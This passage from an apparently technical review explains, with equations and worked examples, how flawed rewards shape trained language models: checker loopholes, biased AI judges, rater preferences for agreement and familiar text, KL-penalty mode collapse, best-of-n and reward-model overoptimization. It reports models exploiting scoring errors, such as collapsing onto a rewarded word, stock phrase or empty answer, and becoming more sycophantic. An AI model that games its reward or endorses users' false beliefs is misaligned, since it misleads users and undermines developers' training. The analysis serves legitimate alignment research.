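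$$p\,(s_F-\bar{s}).$$

A *confident mistake* is a shared error for which this product is clearly above zero. When optimization pressure is light, the feature's share of outputs grows in proportion to the product.

Suppose that 5 percent of Qwen's untrained answers contained the word "Python", and that the other answers were correct 20.6 percent of the time. The average score would be about 0.25, so the word would have a score advantage of about 0.75. Multiplying that advantage by the word's 5 percent frequency gives a product of about 0.04. Egashira and colleagues also trained a different Qwen model, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, so the product was zero and the faulty rule had no effect.

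Both parts of the product change as the model learns. In further runs, the checker accepted "Python" only some of the time. If it accepts the word half the time, and the answers that contain it are otherwise wrong, those answers score 0.5 on average. That is more than the untrained model scores by trying to do the sums, but less than it scores once it gets 85 percent of them right. The results are consistent with this. At 50 percent acceptance, the models didn't exploit the word and learned arithmetic with only a slight delay. At 80 percent, Qwen began to collapse, started to recover after about step 100, and ended below the level it reached with an accurate checker. At 100 percent, doing the sums can never score higher than using the word, and neither model recovered.

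Egashira and colleagues analyze their results with a related quantity, *conditional advantage*, which measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers. It compares answers that have the feature with the model's average answer, using the correct scores instead of the faulty checker's. Gupta and Joshi cite a low conditional advantage to explain why the models ignored the word when the checker accepted it half the time. That can't be the reason, because how often the checker accepts the word affects the checker's scores but not the correct ones.

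Conditional advantage does help predict how much damage a feature will do if it spreads. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Two of the phrases tended to appear in answers that were worse than average by almost the same small amount. One appeared in 12.8 percent of the untrained model's answers, and training on it produced a model that repeated its instructions over and over and got 2 percent of the sums right. The other appeared in 5.9 percent of answers, and OLMo stopped using it and got 89 percent of the sums right. These were single runs, but across the experiment common phrases that accompanied bad answers tended to cause collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear.

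### Errors that nobody planted

Across the studies they survey, Gupta and Joshi find that the structure of an error determines what kind of harm it does, while its rate affects how large the harm is. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while those it can't trigger gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects. For example, when researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones, the loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

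Models also find errors that nobody planted. One AI judge tended to accept answers that began with certain stock phrases, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became one such phrase. With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model started giving empty answers and the judge accepted them. The other five runs used the same judge, so whether a model came across the error depended partly on chance. In a study that planted eight biases in AI judges, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

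But a checker can reward wrong answers consistently without making them more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks. One version of the training rewarded the model for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other rewarded it for passing about a hundred additional tests instead.

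The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the model trained on them did 0.20 points worse than the other model, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely according to the statistical analysis. Programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones made up 14.5 percent of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, with no clear trend. About half of these programs were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the additional tests.

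Several things seem to have kept these errors from growing. A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so it has an advantage over failing programs but not over correct ones. The errors were also specific to each task. In the largest group of wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model had no single trick it could use everywhere. For most of the recurring errors that Zhang checked, untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as trained models did, among programs that passed the weak tests.

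In about 12 percent of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed was incorrect, so training rewarded only mistakes. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families showed no growth either, though for one family the test had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points. All the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claims about larger ones.

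### From checkers to people

The experiments with arithmetic, AI judges and programming tests all use automatic checkers. Gupta and Joshi's survey excludes models of human preferences, except where they help explain checkers. Of the 46 studies it covers that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. So the evidence is narrow even for checkers, and applying it to people calls for more caution.

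Total collapse seems less likely with human raters. Unlike a fixed program, people can notice when a model's answers become repetitive or absurd and change how they judge them. They also usually give some weight to the truth, whereas the checker that accepted "Python" ignored everything else in the answer. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study rated long correct answers above long wrong ones. If a policy can explain the moon illusion correctly at the same length, that answer may score higher than the magnifying-glass story. The confident style would then spread without the falsehood, much as the polite opening word spread through answers that were still mostly correct. The danger is greater on questions where the policy can produce the style but not the right answer.

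In another respect, human judgments may be more dangerous than the experiments suggest. The models failed to exploit a word that the checker accepted half the time because the checker scored each answer separately and always accepted correct answers, which eventually beat the word. But when raters compare the magnifying-glass story with the correct answer and prefer the story 60 percent of the time, the story still scores higher even after the policy has learned to give the correct answer.

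Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on 30,847 judgments by 227 real raters, with mixed results. Longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, each won about 73 percent of the comparisons in which the two answers differed in that respect. After direct preference optimization, the average answer from a small Qwen model grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the share of answers with formatting, adjusted for length, rose only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the margin of error.

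Feature frequency doesn't explain the difference, since more than half of the base policy's answers already had formatting. One possible explanation is that the 73 percent win rate overstates how much people liked the formatting itself, because formatted answers may also have been longer or better. Longer answers may sometimes have deserved to win, too, so rater error may not account for all of the growth in length. The policy did learn some preference for formatting during training. Its implied scores predicted people's choices 6.6 percentage points more accurately when only one of the two answers had formatting than when both or neither did, even though its own use of formatting had barely changed.

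## How a slight preference becomes a nearly constant behavior

In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, the model used the names that simulated raters preferred in almost every output, while real raters' preference for formatting barely changed the model's behavior. How often a preferred feature appears depends partly on the KL penalty, since without it the optimal policy would always give the highest-scoring answer.

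### The best policy under a penalty

For any base policy and any set of scores, exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}.$$

The formula multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of β times its score, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

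Shapira and colleagues include a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives $r=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_0}+\ln Z\right)$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ scores highest.

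With two answers, $Z$ cancels out of the odds:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(A)}{\pi_\beta(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)}.$$

Suppose the base policy produces the magnifying-glass story 20 percent of the time and the correct explanation the rest of the time, so the odds of the story are 0.25. If raters prefer the story 60 percent of the time, the score gap is 0.405, and each unit of β multiplies those odds by 1.5. If they instead prefer the correct explanation 60 percent of the time, each unit divides the odds by 1.5.

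| Optimization pressure β | Share of wrong answers if raters prefer them 60/40 | Share of wrong answers if raters prefer correct ones 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 7% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

The same multiplication also magnifies good judgment. Raters who are right only 60 percent of the time can produce a policy that is right 99.6 percent of the time.

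In the middle column, the story becomes more common from the start, but its share doesn't exceed the raters' 60 percent preference for it until β reaches about 4.4. At lower pressure, training spreads the error without amplifying it relative to the raters' preferences.

The penalty does little to stop this because the policy doesn't have to move far. A policy that always told the story would be ln(5), or about 1.61 nats, from the base policy. At β = 10, the penalty for this distance is 0.16 points, while telling the story every time instead of 20 percent of the time raises the score by 0.32.

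Developers often use pressures well above 10. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. At that pressure, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by more than $10^{43}$. This figure describes the optimum, which training may not reach, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores.

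*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse because the exponential is never zero and every output the base policy can produce therefore keeps some probability. That is true in a strict sense, but the remaining probability can be tiny. The correct explanation of the moon illusion still appears 6 percent of the time at β = 10, but at β = 1,000 it would appear less than once in $10^{175}$ answers.

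### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n can produce the same kind of jump. Suppose 5 percent of the base policy's outputs cite an invented study, and these outputs always score highest. Best-of-n returns such an output whenever the n samples include at least one, which has probability $1-0.95^n$. That is 5 percent for n = 1, 56 percent for n = 16 and 96 percent for n = 64. If outputs with an invented study always scored lowest, best-of-n would return one only when all n samples cited an invented study, which has probability 0.25 percent for n = 2 and practically zero for n = 16.

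Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of a preference has no effect. If the base policy produces the story 20 percent of the time, best-of-16 returns it 97 percent of the time, whether raters favor it by 60 to 40 or by 51 to 49, as long as the reward model ranks it first. Under the KL-penalized objective, raising the story's share to 94 percent with a 51 to 49 preference would require a β of about 100.

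Scores usually vary among both flawed and sound outputs, so the two groups' scores overlap. Shapira and colleagues therefore use each output's quantile $U$, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies the output's probability by $nU^{n-1}$. For n = 16, an output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while the median output becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only outputs in roughly the top 17 percent become more likely, so a flaw becomes more common if enough of those outputs have it.

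### When a flaw spreads

The moon example has only two scores. Shapira and colleagues ask what happens to a flaw when flawed and sound outputs can have any scores. They study sycophancy, in the sense of endorsing a user's false belief, but their theorems apply to any behavior an observer can identify in an output.

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the output has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under a policy is then the flaw's share of outputs. According to the reweighting formula, its share after training is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$, which is itself the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the original share leaves

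$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, so the flaw becomes more common exactly when the base policy's flawed outputs have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than its other outputs. The right-hand side depends only on the base policy and the scores, so in principle a developer could calculate the change before training.

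If a flaw is either present or absent, training multiplies its odds by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's flawed outputs and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. The flaw becomes more common if $m_1 > m_0$.

When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and only average scores matter. The change is then approximately

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

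where $p$ is the flaw's share under the base policy and $\Delta$ is the *reward tilt*, the average score of outputs with the flaw minus the average score of outputs without it, on the same prompt. Under light pressure, a flaw spreads if its tilt is positive. This is the condition for a confident mistake again, since $(1-p)\Delta$ equals the difference between the flawed outputs' average score and the overall average. In the moon example, the approximation gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.405, or a rise of 6.5 points at β = 1. The exact rise is 7.3 points.

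The paper's appendix also shows that, at any pressure β, the flaw's share changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance between the flaw and the score under the policy at that β. For the two moon answers, that rate is 0.405 times the share of wrong answers times the share of correct ones, which peaks at about 10 percentage points per unit of β.

### Rare outputs with very high scores

Under stronger optimization pressure, a group's average score can be misleading. The exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few very high-scoring outputs can outweigh the rest of their group.

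Suppose every correct explanation of the moon illusion scores 1. The magnifying-glass story usually scores 0, but one version in a hundred includes a detail that raters especially like and scores 3. The story's average score is 0.03, so its tilt is −0.97. If the story starts at 20 percent of outputs, its share falls to 10 percent at β = 1, then rises to 15 percent at β = 2, 51 percent at β = 3 and 88 percent at β = 4. A developer who tested only at low β would conclude that training removes the error.

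Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which the rare high scorers are correct answers. With the same numbers and the roles reversed, the story rises to 36 percent at β = 1 and drops below 1 percent at β = 4. Extra pressure moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, so it can help when the highest-scoring answers are correct.

### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The theorems so far take the scores as given. To connect them to raters, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't. If $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the flawed answer in such a pair, they calculate

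$$B(x)=\text{average over mixed pairs of }\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

$B(x)$ is the raters' average log-odds in favor of the flaw. If their preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the reward tilt. This holds because the log-odds for each pair are the gap between the two scores, and the average of these gaps equals the gap between the average scores.

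Raters can prefer the mistaken answer in most comparisons without making the tilt positive, because lopsided choices have more weight than close ones in an average of log-odds. Suppose that 90 percent of the versions of the magnifying-glass story beat the correct explanation by 60 to 40, while the other 10 percent include something absurd and lose by 99 to 1. Raters then prefer the story in 54 percent of its comparisons with the correct explanation. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so under the lightest pressure the story becomes slightly rarer.

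That protection doesn't last, because the policy can drop the absurd tellings and keep the popular ones. In this example, the story's share of outputs starts to rise at a β of about 0.1, and by β = 10 it has grown from 20 percent to 93 percent.

Raters who are right more often than not can still train a model to be wrong, if the policy can find the versions of the error that fool nearly everyone. Suppose 90 percent of the story's tellings lose to the correct explanation by 60 to 40, and the other 10 percent win by 99 to 1. Raters then choose the correct explanation in 54 percent of mixed pairs, but the tilt is about +0.09, and at β = 1 the story's share already rises from 20 percent to 72 percent.

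When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, $B(x)$ can even have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers, three of which form a loop in which raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. The average log-odds favor agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting scores favor correction by 0.066. They also prove that the sign is correct if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, an average error of 2 percentage points can reduce the bias by at most 0.22. A bias of 0.405 would therefore keep its sign, but an average error of 4 points would be too large to guarantee that.

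Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favor agreement. An agreeable answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and judge the correction wrong. The second explanation leads them to conjecture that bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

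### Testing whether tilt predicts the change

Researchers tested whether reward models favor agreement, using factual questions that come with a user's opinion. One user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user doubts the model's answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate and corrected mistakes. They then scored the answers with public reward models, all trained on people's comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

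The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicted the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n to a different model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version before approval training.

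The prediction held even though the tilt was measured on one model's scripted answers and the selection used another model's natural answers. That supports the theory. But the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the winners, so the test gives no direct evidence about the human raters behind that model. The two sets of scripted answers may also have differed in style, because Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. They accept that part of the tilt may be a preference for an encouraging tone. Some of the prompts also weren't about errors, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

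The tilt was negative on most prompts, so selecting for a high score on those prompts made the model more truthful. The reward models therefore had no general bias toward agreement that would make every answer less truthful.

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real systems only approximate each of these conditions, which could make the predicted change smaller or larger.

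### Mode-seeking and the shape of the target

A *mode* is a peak in a probability distribution, such as a kind of answer that is more common than similar answers. Researchers often explain why trained models give a narrow range of answers by calling reinforcement learning *mode-seeking*. This explanation relies on KL divergence being asymmetric.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ has to match a target distribution $p$. The *reverse* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, averages over the policy's outputs, so it heavily penalizes outputs that are rare under the target but only lightly penalizes leaving out something the target includes. The *forward* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the target's outputs, so it penalizes omissions most. If the target has two separate peaks and the policy can only form a single bell curve, minimizing the reverse divergence places the curve on one peak,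 while minimizing the forward divergence stretches it across both.

The rewritten objective near the start of this section contains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, a reverse divergence, so training with the usual penalty minimizes the mode-seeking kind. But the direction of the divergence does not necessarily cause the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't apply to language models, because it relies on the policy being too simple to match its target. A policy flexible enough to form two peaks can match a two-peaked target exactly. Both divergences are then zero, so minimizing either one gives the same policy. The target itself, $\pi_\beta$, matters more than the choice of divergence, and it is defined by the scores, the base policy and the pressure together. At common settings, most of its probability already lies on one kind of answer, so a policy that collapses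 is optimizing the objective correctly.

They also derive the pressure at which a higher-scoring but initially rarer answer becomes as common as its rival. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two base probabilities, divided by the difference in score. For the magnifying-glass story, this is ln(4)/0.405, or about 3.4. Above that pressure, the story is more common than the correct explanation.

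Reversing the penalty doesn't remove the problem. If developers penalize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ instead, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\beta\,(\Lambda-r(y))},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the moon example, this policy tells the story 81 percent of the time at β = 10, compared with 94 percent under the usual penalty. At β = 100 the figure is 98 percent. The correct explanation fades more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially, but it still fades. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some training with GRPO may have estimated this forward penalty by accident.

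If two answers score the same, however, the formula leaves their ratio where the base policy had it, at any pressure. In one of the paper's experiments, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format, and 0 otherwise. With ordinary training, all but one run settled on a single answer, in most cases "1", which the base policy already favored. The target can account for a strong lean toward "1", but not for any run that settled on "2". Sampling noise probably helped push runs toward a single answer, along with the larger updates that common outputs receive in Sinha and colleagues' account.

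GX-Chen and colleagues address this by adjusting the scores so that every answer above some threshold is equally likely under the target. With this change, many runs produced "1" and "2" about equally often. In the moon question, if both answers scored above the threshold, the story would make up only half of the outputs, however raters had voted. If the threshold fell between the two scores, the story would dominate as before.

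The results on open-ended chat prompts are less dramatic. Standard training reduced the average number of distinct kinds of response from 4.01 to between 3.88 and 3.96, well within the margin of error. The abstract of the later conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is also more careful about the penalty. It describes the penalty as shaping both the target and the divergence that training minimizes, so the penalty's direction has some effect.

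### A taste for familiar text

Exact ties between answers may be rare in approval training, because raters seem to slightly prefer text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) calls this *typicality bias* and cites psychological research that found people like things they have encountered before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To model the bias, they use the base policy's own probabilities as a measure of how typical a text is. The score is then

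$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

plus noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is what the answer deserves, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Inserting this into the reweighting formula turns $e^{\beta\alpha\ln\pi_0}$ into $\pi_0^{\alpha\beta}$, so the best policy satisfies

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

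The base probability now has an exponent above one, which makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. If two equally good answers have base probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, an exponent of 2 changes them to 69 and 31 percent, and an exponent of 5 to 88 and 12 percent. This gap keeps widening as optimization pressure grows, unlike the ratio between answers with equal scores.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and used two large base models to measure how typical each answer was. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, both highly statistically significant. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell only to 0.46 and 0.49.

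These values can't be used directly in the exponent because they measure typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the exponent at β = 10 would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7.

Among pairs with equal correctness ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in the typicality gap multiplied an answer's odds of being the more helpful one by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. Both are slightly below the 1.5 in the moon example. Under the reweighting formula with β = 10, an advantage of that size multiplies an answer's odds by at least 33.

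In four other preference datasets, base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer about 52 to 62 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets lacked the separate correctness ratings that the main test relied on, so the preferred answers may have been more probable partly because they were better. Also, GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, and part of another came from automatic methods.

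Raters' preference for familiar answers becomes an error when the familiar answer is false, as with a popular misconception about the moon. HelpSteer doesn't test that case directly, but the adjusted estimates suggest that raters reward familiarity in addition to correctness. A wrong answer that sounds familiar enough could therefore outscore a correct one that sounds strange.

### How narrow trained models become

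Several measurements suggest that trained models settle on one answer more often than people would. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that after preference training, a model's answers all had the same meaning for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The figure doesn't measure how many of those answers were wrong. Liu also found that training on example answers preserved variety, while direct preference optimization reduced it.

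*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. Such models may still be able to produce the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one response, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

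Approval training doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's outputs, and it isn't the only possible cause when variety falls. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite one study in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but didn't meaningfully change the variety of answers to instructions. In another study they cite, some model families lost most of their variety while learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training.

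Their own experiments concern imitation. They measured how often two independent answers to the same survey question match, and divided the rate for a model by the rate for people. Three of the four models they started with had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers matched much more often than people's did. After enough training on real survey responses, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

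When data are scarce, a model trained by imitation can have more or less variety than its data, and on programming problems some of the models began with more variety than the human solutions. But Skobelev and colleagues prove that this mismatch shrinks as the model fits its data better. More preference data does not reduce the concentration in $\pi_\beta$. It makes the estimate of the raters' 60/40 split more accurate, but the objective still multiplies the odds by $1.5^{\beta}$.

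## How selecting for high scores selects for scoring mistakes

A reward model that learned the raters' 60/40 split exactly would score the magnifying-glass story 0.405 above the correct explanation. Real reward models estimate scores from limited data, so they overrate some answers and underrate others. These errors may cancel out across all of the base policy's outputs, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because an output is more likely to score highest if the reward model overrates it.

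### The best of a hundred

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error of a randomly picked output averages 0. If we instead draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that average, or about 1.77. The selected output's average score is therefore twice its average true quality, even though the scoring is unbiased across all outputs.

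The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked.

How much of a high score reflects quality depends on how much quality and error vary. If both average zero, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

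$$s\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the error had a variance of 3 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs would have an average score of about 5.02, but an average quality of only 1.25.

A reward model's errors persist throughout training, whereas raters' random mistakes average out. The model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a policy that learns to produce an overrated answer gets the inflated score on every attempt.

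Selection still helps in this simple case. With equal variances, expected quality rises from 0 for a random output to 1.09 for the highest-scoring of 10, 1.77 for the highest-scoring of 100 and 2.29 for the highest-scoring of 1,000. Choosing the best of 100 by true quality would give 2.51. Harder selection on the score never lowers expected quality here, so the errors must have some further property for quality to fall.

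### When quality falls

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert also gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four types in 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied them to reward models. The normal-distribution example is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selection picks up noise along with quality. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes outputs beyond the range in which the score tracked quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy may then write answers far longer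 than anyone wants, which Gao and colleagues report seeing in other experiments.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Well-informed answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

A small change to the normal example makes quality fall. Suppose 99 percent of outputs receive accurate scores, which follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The other 1 percent cite an invented study. They score 6, but their true quality is −2.

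| Outputs drawn | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 4.72 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

With 10 draws, an invented study rarely turns up, and the policy mostly benefits from the accurate scores. With 1,000 draws, one almost always turns up and is selected. The score keeps rising with more draws, but quality peaks at around 13 and then falls. Researchers use the term *overoptimization* for optimizing a learned score so far that true quality levels off or falls. It happens here because the scoring error depends on a feature that also makes outputs worse.

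Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can keep earning higher scores on new prompts, because the score has stopped measuring what people want.

### A stand-in for the raters

Measuring overoptimization takes a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on contractors' rankings, and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or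 PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the curves that best matched the gold scores were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The paper calls them α and β, but its β has nothing to do with optimization pressure.

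For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curve shapes, so they may not hold elsewhere. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats from the base policy, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

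They attribute the eventual fall in gold score, which $b$ controls, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters was no better at exploiting the proxy than one with 1.2 billion. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

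Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy 10 nats from its base may therefore be heavily overoptimized if it came from best-of-n but barely optimized if it came from reinforcement learning. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

At any given distance from the base policy, training with a KL penalty produced a higher proxy score than training without one, but no better gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments. Still, the result suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy can go in exploiting scoring errors but does not steer it away from them.

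The experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so it measured only the proxies' failure to match them. The gold model had learned from real people, so if they liked the magnifying-glass story, the experiment may have counted learning to tell it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call the mismatch between labels and what people actually want another source of overoptimization, and they name its absence from their experiment as the main limitation.

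Using real labels does not solve this problem if the evaluation relies on the same raters. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model, and scored it with the other. Scoring with the second model could reveal errors peculiar to the first, but not errors that the raters made in both halves of the data.

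### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the new summaries beat those in the dataset.

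As the models moved away from the base policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weaker penalties, win rates peaked after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly got worse.

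With a limited dataset, these methods may not penalize answers that nobody has judged. Suppose one rater prefers explanation A of the moon illusion to explanation B, another prefers B to A, and nobody sees explanation C. The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of A has changed relative to that of B. If the base policy gives A and B equally often, the loss is lowest for any policy that also gives them equally often. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent of the time meets this condition, but so does one that gives each 5 percent of the time and gives C the other 90 percent, whether or not C is a good explanation.

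Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the length of a trained model's answer predicted how much more probable training had made that answer. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the base policy. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one limited in how far it can change, relies more on simple features and extrapolates from them. If so, a strong penalty may keep a policy near its base and still leave it with a crude preference for length.

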